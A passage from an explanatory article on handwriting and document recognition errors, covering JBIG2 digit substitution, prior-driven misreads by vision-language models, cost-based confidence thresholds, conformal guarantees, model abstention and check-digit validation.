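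Xerox released the first software patches on 22 August, after Kriesel had tested one and found the pattern matching gone, but installing them took longer. In the comments under Xerox's *Scanning Software Patches Ready* (2013), one customer still reported altered numbers. A Xerox manager who visited him said none appeared once the right patch was on the machine. Another customer's machine accepted the patch but never installed it. Kriesel doubted all the owners would hear of the problem, because Xerox sold through dealers and had no central list of customers. The patch also could not repair old files, because they no longer contained the original digits.

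From March 2015, the German Federal Office for Information Security banned federal agencies from using compression based on pattern matching for scans with legal significance (Johnson, 2015, *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content*). The ban includes the version that stores the differences, although Kriesel describes that version as lossless. The ban doesn't name JBIG2, and other uses of that format seem to remain legal.

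Kriesel's examples all involve small printed digits. Handwritten digits vary more, so software of this kind should confuse them less often. But an error at this stage would get past most of the checks in a form-reading system. The recogniser would give the false 8 a high score because the image does show an 8. Two keyers who typed the field independently from the image would both enter an 8, and so would the person who settled any dispute between them. Only a check against the original paper, or a rule that the false number happens to break, could expose the error.

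### Text that is likely but not on the page

NIST's system read "tranquility" as "TRONGUIIJTY", an obvious error. A VLM rarely produces such nonsense, because it combines the evidence of the image with learned patterns of language. But those patterns can also lead it to choose a common name over one that fits the handwriting better. Suppose a handwritten surname fits "Smyth" three times as well as "Smith", but Smiths are fifty times as common among the people who fill in the form. Combining the two gives odds of 50 to 3 in favour of Smith, or a probability of 94%.

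VLMs don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but training rewards them for getting close to its result. Of people whose surname looks like that on paper, 94% are called Smith, so the score is calibrated. But everyone called Smyth who writes that way still goes into the database under the wrong name.

If a digit in an identity number fits a 1 three times as well as a 7, and neither digit is more common in that position, the probability of a 1 is only 75%. Most systems would send that field to a person. In an ambiguous name, however, the patterns of language can change the answer, and they raise the score above what the ink alone would justify. Asking a VLM how sure it is does not reliably expose such cases.

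In a prior-driven error, the model writes what is linguistically likely instead of what is on the page. In *WILDHANDBENCH*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common such errors are. The researchers, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, collected 500 handwritten documents, two-thirds of them in simplified Chinese and most of the others in English. The documents include letters, medical records, business papers, school notes and calligraphy. About three-quarters are plain text, and the rest are tables and formulas. The researchers ran 18 models on them and had people transcribe the same images in a single pass, without help.

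The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 71.85% overall, and the people scored 77.09%. Both figures are averages of separate scores for text, tables and formulas. The people did better on tables (74.8 against 60.4) and formulas (86.6 against 79.4), but the model did better on plain text (75.7 against 69.9).

That lead needs careful interpretation, because people often wrote a question mark for a character they could not read, and a question mark lowers the score as much as a wrong character does. A guess is sometimes right, so the scoring favours a reader who always guesses. In a tax office, a question mark would be better, because it sends the field to someone who can look again.

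Gemini 3.1 Pro's transcription of one of the medical records reads like an ordinary record despite several errors. The doctor had noted acute inflammation of the abdominal lymph nodes, acute enteritis and inflammation of the end of the small intestine. The human transcriber left most of this as question marks, while the model got the third diagnosis right but replaced the first two with diverticulitis and polyps of the colon. Where the doctor had told the patient to continue taking oral medicine, the model named two drugs and gave a dose of 50 mg three times a day for one of them. It also put a different name in the doctor's signature.

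Some examples are less extreme. In a handwritten copy of a famous poem, the writer had reversed two characters, and the model put them back in the standard order. In a personal letter, the model wrote "parameter" instead of "prefix".

### How to count a prior-driven error

To classify errors, Zhang and colleagues compare a transcription with the correct text and pick out the segments that differ. A separate language model, Qwen3-8B-Base, then calculates the perplexity of both versions of each segment. Perplexity measures how hard it is for a language model to predict a text, so common wording has low perplexity and unusual wording has high perplexity. If the wrong version has lower perplexity than the correct one, the error counts as prior-driven. Any text that the model adds with no counterpart on the page counts automatically. The prior-driven error rate is

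PDE = (characters in prior-driven segments) / (characters in all differing segments)

with the characters counted in the model's version. Say a model replaces one segment with 6 characters of more predictable text, replaces another with 4 characters of less predictable text, and adds 5 characters that are not on the page. Its rate is (6 + 5) / (6 + 4 + 5), or 73%.

The overall rate averages the results for text, tables and formulas. It ranged from 63% to 91% for the models and was 49% for people. These are the figures for some of the readers, in per cent:

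| Reader | Overall score | Prior-driven, text | Prior-driven, tables | Prior-driven, formulas | Prior-driven, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77.1 | 67.0 | 34.5 | 46.4 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 94.8 | 77.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 67.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 90.2 | 71.9 |
| GLM-OCR | 54.1 | 57.0 | 41.9 | 90.9 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 9.5 | 84.1 | 90.0 | 98.4 | 90.8 |

The 91% belongs to a model that could hardly read the documents at all. Among the models that could, the highest rate was 79%.

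The contrast between people and models is weaker than it looks. On plain text, 67% of the human errors were prior-driven, and eight of the 18 models had a lower rate. Much of the overall gap comes from formulas. Models write these in LaTeX, a typesetting code so regular that Zhang and colleagues suspect the measure counts harmless formatting differences as prior-driven errors. On text and tables alone, the prior-driven share averages 51% for people, 69% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and just under 50% for GLM-OCR, a small model built for document reading.

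The measure also doesn't show why an error happened. A model that confuses two similar letters will sometimes produce a more common word by chance, and the error then counts as prior-driven. Another reference model might classify borderline cases differently. The rate excludes omissions, because text that a model leaves out has no characters in its version. It describes the kind of errors a model makes, not how many. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people with a better knowledge of English handwriting might have done better than their transcribers, who were all native speakers of Chinese.

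The benchmark is therefore good evidence that leading models write fluent text that is not on the page, but weaker evidence that people hardly ever do. The question marks are a more practical difference between models and people, because they show where a second look would help.

### Copying a misspelling or correcting it

A more direct test is to put an unlikely word on the page and see whether the model copies it. Two studies from 2026 did this with printed text. Clear print is useful here because it rules out illegibility as the cause of a wrong answer.

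In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 single-page texts in English, Chinese and Korean. In English, they shuffled the inner letters of a word ("standard" became "sdanartd"), swapped letters for similar-looking ones ("stsndord") or replaced the whole word with random letters. They then ran 15 systems on the pages and measured how much the word error rate rose compared with the unaltered text.

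For two conventional recognisers, Tesseract and docTR, the rate on English pages rose by at most 0.7 percentage points. It rose by up to 3.4 points for vision-language models that specialise in reading documents and by up to 6.9 points for general ones. The groups overlap a good deal. For Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, the rate rose by no more than 0.2 points, as little as for the conventional software.

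Lee and colleagues next counted how many of the errors on shuffled words restored the original word. With Tesseract and docTR, none did. Restorations made up 59% of the errors by olmOCR, a VLM for documents, and 24% of those by GPT-5.4-mini. These must be shares of the errors, not of all the altered words as the paper says, because olmOCR made errors on only 4.8% of the shuffled words. It must therefore have restored about 2.8% of them (0.59 × 4.8%). For InternVL3.5, the general model with the largest rise, the same calculation gives about 4.8%. So VLMs copied what was on the page most of the time. Those few per cent would still matter to an office that processes a million words, because every restored word looks correct.

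The alterations also caused errors elsewhere on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.4% of the words on clean pages, but 2.9% of the unaltered words on pages where other words had been shuffled. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose only from 0.35% to 0.41%. The two models were about equally accurate on clean pages, so a test on clean text would not have revealed this difference.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each of 500 pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored the normal spelling of 4.9% of the words with shuffled letters and 6.0% of those with similar-looking letters substituted, but it restored none of the random strings. In some layers, it gave more weight to the image of a shuffled word than to that of the normal one, so it did not simply overlook the change. Of the 20 shuffled words it restored, 19 were in the quarter where shuffling had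 least changed the model's internal numbers for the word. All had seven letters or fewer, but 20 cases are too few to set an exact limit.

Telling two models to transcribe everything exactly and correct nothing usually reduced the extra errors by 30% to 50%. But with that instruction, Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.

In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with Ancient Greek and Arabic, comparing five VLMs with two conventional recognisers, Tesseract and Kraken. Changing the order of the words had little effect. When they altered characters as heavily as their test allowed, the VLMs' character error rate rose by 13 to 42 percentage points in Greek and by 11 to 26 points in Arabic. The conventional recognisers' error rates changed by no more than 6 points in either language.

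These rises don't prove that the VLMs were restoring likely words, because the models may find unfamiliar sequences of characters harder to read, as Karamolegkou and colleagues point out. They compared the probability of each piece of output on ordinary Greek pages with and without the image. A word that remains likely without the image probably comes from language patterns the model has learned. For olmOCR, the image contributed less to wrong but real words than to simple confusions between similar letters, which suggests guessing. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image contributed more to the wrong words, so errors that look the same can have different causes in different models.

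The study also found failures that only VLMs produced, such as endless repetition, formatting code or Latin letters in the middle of an Arabic line. Software can catch those easily. Wrong words are much harder to catch, because in VLM output they were more often real words, which pass a dictionary check.

Lee and colleagues recommend conventional recognisers or carefully chosen document VLMs when the text has to be exact. This is sound advice for print, but the choice is harder for handwriting because Tesseract, a conventional recogniser, did far worse than Qwen3-VL-8B on the Swiss signature lists.

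### Names, codes and numbers

Neither alteration test shows what happens to digits on a form. Lee and colleagues left out numbers and mixtures of letters and digits when they chose what to alter, and neither study used handwriting. The Baidu benchmark does use handwriting, but it has no separate results for numbers or names. The conclusions here about form fields are therefore partly inference.

Names are the most vulnerable to unnoticed misreads. Many are short and differ by one or two letters from a more common name, and Qwen3-VL-4B restored words most often under these conditions. Readers who rely on likelihood are also most confident in their mistakes when a name is rare. In the Swiss test, error rates were much higher for surnames than for dates of birth, which fits this explanation, though letters are harder to read than digits in any case.

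A random code, such as a serial number, has no similar common word that the software might substitute for it. Consistent with this, Qwen3-VL-4B never turned a random string back into the original word. However, it got about 17% of the strings slightly wrong, and for 4% it gave something quite different, usually a prominent word from elsewhere on the page. If the same thing happened on a form, the software might fill one box with the content of another. Codes that contain a recognisable word or a familiar prefix are presumably at more risk than random ones.

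Models probably read plain digits mostly from the ink rather than from context. A handwritten prescription in the Baidu collection lists sixteen herbs with their quantities. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied all sixteen quantities correctly but replaced three of the herbs, for example red peony root with white. One prescription is weak evidence, and the same model invented the 50 mg dose in the medical record, along with the rest of that line.

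Some numbers on forms also follow patterns. A birth year usually starts with 19 or 20, a postcode belongs to the town beside it, and a total equals the sum of the lines above. A VLM that reads the whole page has learned these patterns along with the spelling of words. Suppose a taxpayer adds 1,200 and 350 and writes 1,650. If the model returns 1,550, it has misread the field, but the check that compares the total with its lines will pass because the model has corrected the sum.

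## Confidence thresholds and the decision to ask a person

An organisation has to choose the confidence score above which the system accepts a field. Accepting every reading would store all the system's misreads, but rejecting them all would save nobody any work. The best threshold depends on the cost of keying, the cost of a misread, and how often keyers make mistakes.

### Weighing a misread against a keyer's time

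Let q be the probability that the machine's reading of a field is wrong, and L the cost of an accepted misread. If the system accepts the field, the expected cost is q × L. If it rejects the field, the organisation pays c for the keying, and the keyer gets the field wrong with probability h. A keyer's error does the same damage as a machine's, so the expected cost of rejection is c + h × L. Accepting is cheaper when

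q × L < c + h × L

or, after dividing both sides by L,

q < c/L + h

Suppose keying a field costs $0.10, a wrong value costs $20, and keyers get 0.3% of fields wrong. The highest acceptable chance of error is then 0.10/20 + 0.003 = 0.008, or 0.8%, so the system should accept a reading only if it is more than 99.2% likely to be right. If a reading has a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected cost is $0.40 if the system accepts it and $0.16 if a keyer types the field instead. If the chance is 0.5%, accepting costs $0.10 and keying still costs $0.16.

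The limit changes a great deal with the cost of an error:

| Cost of a wrong value | c/L | Highest acceptable chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% | 10.3% |
| $20 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| $500 | 0.02% | 0.32% |

Using the same threshold for every field on a form would send too many ages to keyers or let through too many wrong account numbers. However expensive an error is, the limit on the machine's chance of error never falls below h, because at h the keyer is as likely to be wrong as the machine. Lowering the limit further requires more accurate keying, which costs more.

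The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In the usual version, set out in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), an error costs 1, a rejection costs r, and the system rejects a reading if its probability of being right is 1 − r or less. If r includes the keyer's mistakes and is expressed as a fraction of L, it equals c/L + h, and the two rules are the same. The 2023 paper also lets the cost of rejection vary from one image to another.

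That flexibility matters because keyers make more mistakes on bad handwriting. In the 2000 census, Conklin found errors, by his strict definition, in about 5% of the fields sent to keyers. With h at 5%, the limit in the example rises from 0.8% to 5.5%, because an office gains less by passing on a field that the keyer will also misread one time in twenty. However, h should be the keyers' error rate on fields close to the threshold, which are easier than the average rejected field.

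The limit applies to whole fields, but many recognisers score single characters. Wilson and colleagues explain that a system can multiply the character scores to get a field score, but only after converting them into realistic probabilities. If errors are independent, each digit of a nine-digit identity number must be about 99.91% likely to be right for the whole number to be 99.2% likely to be right.

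### Choosing a threshold from counted errors

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the limit. If the probabilities are accurate, the extra fields accepted when the limit is loosened slightly have an error rate close to that limit. Suppose an office raises the limit from 0.8% to 1.0% and the system accepts another 50 fields in 10,000. Those 50 should contain about 0.45 errors (50 × 0.9%). The office could work out its error rate from unlabelled forms by adding up the expected errors from each such step.

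The calculation requires complete knowledge of the probabilities, which are usually unknown in practice, according to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010). The overconfident recogniser in the earlier calibration example gave 800 answers an average score of 0.998, but 16 of them were wrong. If these were whole fields with the costs above, the rule would accept them, and the misreads would cost $320. Having people key all 800 would cost $128, including the cost of their mistakes.

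An organisation can avoid relying on the scores as probabilities by counting errors on labelled fields. Wilson and colleagues sort the readings by confidence score, remove them from the bottom of the list, and calculate the error rate among those that remain. The same calibration example gives three points:

| Rejected | Accepted | Misreads among accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
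| 0 | 1,000 | 70 | 7.0% |
| 80 | 920 | 34 | 3.7% |
| 200 | 800 | 16 | 2.0% |

An error-rejection curve plots the last column against the share of readings rejected. If the scores were unrelated to accuracy, the curve would stay flat at 7%, because the system would be rejecting readings at random. A steeper fall means that the scores better separate misreads from correct readings. In NIST's test on census answers, every system got at least 40% wrong when it rejected nothing, but the best one got only 6.3% wrong on the half it accepted. If that system's error rate without rejection was 40%, the rejected half contained about 37 of every 40 errors.

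The curve gives the average error rate for all accepted fields, but the cost rule applies to the next field to accept or reject. An acceptable average can therefore include a group of fields that people should key. For example, a manager who wants an error rate below 4% could stop after rejecting 80 fields, but 18 of the next 120 readings are wrong, an error rate of 15%. At the costs above, accepting those 120 readings costs $360, while keying them costs about $19.

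To set the threshold, Wilson and colleagues have people key in two samples of real forms. The developers train the recogniser on one sample and draw the curve from the other. The samples must be separate because a recogniser makes fewer errors on its training images than on new ones, so a threshold based on the training sample would be too low and let through more misreads than planned. Both samples must resemble the forms the system will process, and the office should repeat the measurement periodically during normal use.

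The office then looks for a row in the table where both the error rate and the rejection rate are acceptable. If there is none, Wilson and colleagues see four options: buy a better system, improve its training, relax the requirements or give up on OCR for this job.

Software compares the machine's readings with the keyed ones, and people check the original form only where the two differ. If the keyer and the machine make the same mistake, this method wrongly counts it as a correct reading.

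A single threshold may also be too crude. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) concludes that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off if the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class, which means ten for digits. If a recogniser often reads stray marks as 1s, for example, a stricter threshold for 1s would catch many of these errors without rejecting good 4s.

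The scores, though, only need to be accurate enough to put each field on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the system accepts anything above 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But a threshold near 0.992 lies in the range where accuracy is hardest to measure.

### Reading bank cheques in the 1990s

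In the 1990s, banks considered an automatic cheque reader worth using if it read half of all cheques correctly, misread no more than 1% and left the other 49% to people. At that limit, almost 2% of the amounts the reader accepted would be wrong, because it would misread 1 cheque for every 50 it read correctly.

LeCun's group built one of the first systems to reach that target on a realistic mixture of business and personal cheques. It read the amount in digits and ignored the amount in words. The software looked for places where the amount might be and cut each one into characters in many different ways. The LeNet-5 network then scored the pieces, and could also label a piece as rubbish. Finally, the software selected the best reading that formed a valid amount.

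The confidence score depended on how the best reading compared with all the alternatives. If the best reading had a weight of 90 and all other valid readings had a combined weight of 10, the score would be 0.90. A smudged cheque with several plausible amounts therefore received a low score, even if one amount had slightly more weight than the others.

On 646 business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and misread 1%. Its predecessor had read 68% correctly, rejected 31% and also misread 1%. The new system therefore cut the human work by almost half without increasing the error rate. But 1% of 646 is only six or seven cheques, so the true error rate could plausibly have been between about 0.3% and 2%. The software had classified all these cheques as machine-printed. An older design handled the handwritten ones, and these results don't show how well it worked.

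Several American banks began using the system in June 1996, and within about two years it was reading millions of cheques a day. At an error rate of 1%, it would misread the amounts on 10,000 of every million cheques.

The same group's tests on MNIST digits showed that a network can get better at choosing which digits to reject without getting better at reading them. Two modifications of LeNet-4, an earlier network, left its error rate unchanged, but the modified versions could reject fewer digits to bring the error rate on the rest down to 0.5%. A buyer who compares only the raw error rates of two products would miss this difference.

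### Correcting doubtful phone numbers

In the Bihar study, the network misread at least one digit in 6% to 8% of the phone numbers. Pant and colleagues calculated how many of these errors would disappear if data entry operators corrected every digit with a score below a set threshold. These are some of their results:

| Form | Threshold | Digits sent to a person | Phone numbers right afterwards | Cost per 10,000 forms (rupees) |
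|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.6 | 0.86% | 95.93% | 6,450 |
| First version | 0.8 | 2.19% | 97.45% | 16,425 |
| First version | 0.9 | 3.45% | 98.47% | 25,875 |
| Second version | 0.6 | 0.47% | 93.33% | 3,525 |
| Second version | 0.8 | 1.44% | 95.12% | 10,800 |
| Second version | 0.9 | 2.37% | 95.52% | 17,775 |

Pant and colleagues summarise the results as more than 98% of numbers read correctly on the first form and more than 95% on the second, with under 3% of the data sent to people. The table supports this claim for the second form, but reaching 98% on the first requires sending people 3.45% of the digits.

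The scores are clearly useful, since the 3.45% of digits that score below 0.9 on the first form include nearly nine-tenths of all the misread digits. But people have to deal with a much larger share of phone numbers than of digits. If doubtful digits are spread evenly, about 30% of ten-digit numbers contain at least one, and only about one form in 27 would get through without any correction. In practice, doubtful digits probably cluster, so more forms would need no correction.

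After correction, about one number in 65 is still wrong on the first form and one in 22 on the second. The calculation assumes that operators correct every digit they see, so all the remaining errors come from misread digits that scored at least 0.9 and were not flagged. If operators got 1% of the digits they see wrong, that would add errors to about 0.3% of the numbers on the first form.

The figures for digits and phone numbers are inconsistent. With the threshold at 0.9, the study reports a final accuracy of 99.79% for digits on the second form. If 0.21% of digits are wrong, at most 2.1% of the ten-digit numbers should contain a wrong digit, but the study reports that 4.48% of the numbers are wrong. The first form has a smaller discrepancy of the same kind. The phone number figures may include other faults, such as missing digits, or one of the columns may contain a mistake. Until someone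 explains the difference, the final error rates are uncertain by a factor of about two.

With that caution, the table can show whether a higher threshold is worth the money. On the first form, raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 costs an extra 9,450 rupees for 10,000 forms. At an average of 9.39 phone numbers per form, this corrects about 960 more numbers, for about 10 rupees (13 US cents) each. On the second form, the same step costs about 18 rupees per number. The project's managers would have to decide whether these amounts were worth paying to avoid a wrong number, which in this project meant that a stranger received a recorded health message and the woman it was meant for did not.

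### Better confidence scores for vision-language models

A VLM can return a confidence score with its answer if the instruction asks for one. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested whether such scores could identify the fields that need human review. The researchers, from the Singapore bank OCBC, used business documents, not handwritten forms: 500 real invoices, 200 synthetic invoices and 200 advertising order forms. They had two VLMs, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, extract items such as the invoice number, the due date and the total, and give each one a confidence score from 0 to 100.

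The models returned the right value for 52% to 64% of the fields, although Jin and colleagues describe VLMs as usually accurate at this task. In the four errors that the paper describes in detail, the model picked the wrong text or included too much, so misread characters may not have been the main reason for the low scores. In one of these errors, Gemini returned the time of printing as the date of issue, with 94% confidence.

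The study measures how well a score separates right from wrong answers by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three right answers have scores of 98, 95 and 90, and two wrong ones have 95 and 80. Of the six possible pairs, the right answer scores higher in four, the wrong answer scores higher in one, and one is tied. The AUROC is therefore 4.5/6, or 0.75. Random scores would average 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

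The VLMs' own confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.74. Even the lowest is slightly better than chance (0.5), although Jin and colleagues call some of these results worse than chance. They also ran each model five times on every document and used the share of matching answers as the confidence score. This gave an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.73, which is no improvement. Repetition exposes errors that vary from run to run, but a model that makes the same mistake all five times still gets the highest possible score.

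The researchers then added evidence from outside the model. For each value, their software calculates 34 measurements in three groups:

- Perception covers the sharpness of the image, the share of easily confused characters such as 0 and O, and whether a conventional recogniser reads the same text at that place.
- Layout compares the position of the value with where the same field appeared on up to 50 similar pages from the past.
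- Validation covers the format, checksums and sums such as net plus tax, and whether a second VLM gives the same answer.

A set of 200 small decision trees, trained on fields with known answers, combines the measurements into one probability. Its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.996. It gave the printing time, which had a stated confidence of 94%, a probability of 8%. Layout influenced the results most, followed by perception, while the VLM's stated confidence ranked in the middle. The content rules added little, partly because these documents contained no identifiers with checksums.

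The comparison gives the combined score an advantage, because the decision trees learned from labelled fields in the same collection and the VLMs did not. But an office that kept its old records would have the same advantage. The gain is also far too large for this difference in training to make the approach useless.

When the two VLMs disagreed, the full system chose the value with the higher probability. These are the shares of fields, in per cent, that it could accept without review at three limits on the error rate among accepted fields:

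| Documents | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 28.1 | 49.4 | 66.5 |
| Synthetic invoices | 68.4 | 72.3 | 81.6 |
| Advertising forms | 41.3 | 70.8 | 83.8 |

With the VLMs' own scores, the system could accept only 0.1% to 7.0% of the fields at the 10% error limit. The improvement to 49–72% is large, but 10% is a very high error rate for a bank. Jin and colleagues write that a single wrongly approved amount or account number is a critical financial and compliance error. If keying a field costs $0.10 and keyers are wrong 0.3% of the time, accepting a field with a 10% chance of error saves money only if a wrong value costs less than about $1. At a 5% chance of error, the break-even cost is about $2.

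The averages also don't show how often the last accepted fields are wrong. On the synthetic invoices, raising the limit from 10% to 20% lets in another 9.3 fields out of every 100. If the actual error rates are at their limits, the number of errors rises from 7.2 to 16.3, so nearly all the additional fields are wrong. The models read only about 60% to 64% of the synthetic invoice fields correctly, and the system had already accepted almost all of those at the 10% limit. On the real invoices, by contrast, the 5% limit leaves about half of the correct values for a person to check.

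Much of this improvement might not carry over to handwriting. The software locates a value by matching it with text from a conventional recogniser, and such recognisers can do very badly on handwriting, as Tesseract did on the Swiss signature lists. The layout measurements are also less useful on a standard form, where the box being read is already known. Agreement with a second VLM and content checks would still be available.

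### What a statistical guarantee covers

Jin and colleagues choose their threshold with Learn-Then-Test, a form of conformal risk control, which uses labelled examples to put a limit on errors in new cases. The operator sets α, the highest acceptable error rate among accepted fields, and δ, the acceptable risk of choosing a threshold whose error rate exceeds α.

For each possible threshold, the software looks at labelled fields that it did not use for training. It counts the fields it would accept, n, and the errors among them, k. It then works out how likely it would be to see k or fewer errors if the true error rate were exactly α. For answers that are either right or wrong, this can be a binomial probability:

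P = Σ C(n, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i fields out of n. If P is δ or less, the threshold passes.

Suppose a threshold accepts 500 labelled fields, α is 10% and δ is 5%. A true error rate of 10% would produce 50 errors on average. The threshold passes with at most 38 errors, because the probability of a result that low would be about 4%, which is below δ. The office therefore has to observe an error rate of 7.6% or lower before it can claim that the true rate is at most 10%. With only 100 accepted fields, it could allow just 4 errors. To support a limit of 0.8%, it would need at least 373 accepted fields with no errors.

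Testing many thresholds increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck, so the method has to correct for this. One way is to start with the strictest threshold, loosen it step by step, and stop at the first one that fails.

The guarantee is "distribution-free", meaning it doesn't require the scores to be calibrated or to follow any particular pattern. If the scores are poor indicators of whether a reading is correct, the limit still holds but the system can accept few fields, which is why it accepted almost none using the VLMs' own scores.

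The guarantee requires future fields to resemble the labelled ones. A new scanner, a redesigned form or a different group of writers can push the error rate above α without the method detecting it. Jin and colleagues consider this a minor problem for a bank, because most documents use familiar layouts, and an unfamiliar one would get a low score and go to a person. That is plausible for layouts, since their score falls when the software finds few similar pages. Unfamiliar handwriting is more dangerous, because misreads of it can get high scores.

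The binomial calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Fields from one document share a scan and often a layout, so 500 fields from 50 invoices provide less evidence than 500 fields from separate invoices. The limit α applies to the average error rate, so the rate for one supplier or writer can be much higher. Jin and colleagues expect the bank's mandatory sample checks, which include automatically approved fields, to supply new labels for updating the threshold.

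### Models that decline to answer

Instead of setting a threshold, an office could tell the model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tried this with two open VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B, on questions about text in documents, photographs, charts and videos. They measured the share of cases in which the model either answered correctly or abstained when its answer would have been wrong.

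The instruction mostly failed. Qwen made the right decision in 43% of cases on average and Gemma in 50%. On the broadest of the four test sets, Qwen scored 42%, the same as if it had answered every question. Rejecting everything would have scored 58%, because Qwen got more than half of the answers wrong.

Other methods worked better than asking the model to rate its own answer, which gave 60% for Qwen and 46% for Gemma. Averaging the probability of the tokens in the answer gave 67% and 66%, and comparing five answers to the same question gave 65% and 71%. In the OCBC result, by contrast, repetition was no better than the model's stated confidence. The two tests used different models, documents and questions, and repetition helps only where the errors vary between runs.

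The best method overall used probes, small networks trained on labelled examples to predict from the VLM's internal values whether its answer is right. Probes raised the averages to 75% for Qwen and 73% for Gemma. They usually worked best on the middle layers, so a VLM may contain information about its own errors that does not show in its final probabilities.

But probes often did poorly on new material. A Qwen probe trained on charts, maps and web pages scored 76% on that kind of image but averaged 54% on the other three sets. Training on the broadest set gave 67% on the others, slightly better than comparing repeated answers. To train a probe, an office would need labelled examples of its own forms and a VLM whose internal numbers it can read. Most commercial services don't provide those numbers.

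Yaqoob, Azfar and Khan (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition*, tested several vision-language models on 2,465 lines of handwritten Urdu from 336 writers. They told the models to output only the transcribed text and did not mention declining. One commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5, still refused to transcribe five lines and explained in English that the handwriting was too hard to read. It refused all five again when the researchers repeated the request. The researchers found these lines unusually difficult even for a fluent reader of Urdu.

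The refusals were therefore sensible, but they caught very few of the errors. An office that relied on refusals alone would send five lines to a person and store the model's transcriptions of the other 2,460, which had an average character error rate of about 27%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite refused nothing and had a lower error rate of 17%. Claude Sonnet 5 might have declined more often if the instruction had allowed it, but the study did not test this.

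InternVL3.5-8B, an open model, instead produced fluent, grammatical Urdu that had nothing to do with the handwriting. Its character error rate was 106%, worse than the 100% it would have received for returning nothing. Yaqoob and colleagues used a compressed version of the model, which may have contributed to the failure.

Even a justified refusal helps only if the receiving software sends the line to a person. All five refusals arrived as ordinary text in place of the transcription, so a program that did not check for them would have stored an English refusal as the transcription of an Urdu line.

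## Checks built into the data, and second readings

A confidence threshold stops only misreads with low scores. To catch a high-scoring misread without human review, the system needs other evidence, such as a check digit calculated from the rest of the number, a related entry on the form, an outside record or a second recogniser's reading.

### Check digits

The issuer of a number can calculate an extra digit from the others and put it at the end. Payment cards and Canadian social insurance numbers use a formula that Hans Peter Luhn, an engineer at IBM, devised in the 1950s. To test a number, the software starts from the right, doubles every second digit and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the values, and the total must be a multiple of 10. The number 407183524 passes, because its total is 40:

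| Digit | 4 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 4 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

If the recogniser reads the 1 as a 7, that position counts 5 (14 minus 9) instead of 2. The total becomes 43, so the number fails the check regardless of the recogniser's confidence score.

The formula catches every misread of a single digit. Doubling turns the digits 0 to 9 into 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which are all different. Misreading one digit, doubled or not, therefore changes the total by 1 to 9, so it can't remain a multiple of 10. A dropped or added digit gives the number the wrong length, which is even easier to detect.

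If several digits are wrong, their effects can cancel out. About one in ten randomly garbled numbers passes, because the total is equally likely to end in any digit. Some realistic errors always pass. If the recogniser reads both 4s in the example as 9s, each adds 5 to the total, and 907183529 passes with a total of 50. Both 4s could easily be misread this way, because a person whose 4s look like 9s may well write them that way throughout.

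Even so, the check is very effective. In the earlier example of a million nine-digit numbers, only about 900 of the 44,000 wrong numbers have more than one wrong digit. Two random substitutions cancel out one time in nine, so about 100 wrong numbers would pass the check. If errors clustered as they did in NIST's test, up to 14,000 numbers would have more than one wrong digit, and about 1,500 could pass.

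A failed check doesn't show which digit is wrong. In each of the nine positions, exactly one replacement would make the number pass. Software can choose the replacement that best fits the image, but the check can't detect a wrong choice because all of these replacements pass it.

International bank account numbers (IBANs) have two check digits. To check them, the software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces letters with numbers (A with 10, B with 11 and so on) and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. In a version without letters, the digits 40718352 need the check digits 52, because 4,071,835,252 divided by 97 leaves 1. If the recogniser reads the first 4 as a 9, the remainder is 74, so the check fails.

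This method also catches every single-digit misread, because the error changes the number by 1 to 9 times a power of ten, which is never divisible by the prime 97. A random number passes one time in 97, compared with one in ten for Luhn's formula. Two 4s misread as 9s would go undetected only if they were 48 places apart, which is farther apart than any two digits in an ordinary account number.

Neither method can detect a valid number that belongs to someone else, such as one a taxpayer copied from a spouse's card. Institutions can add check digits only to numbers they issue, so wages, birth dates and vote counts have none. U.S. Social Security numbers and most phone numbers don't have them either.

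### Totals, ranges and records

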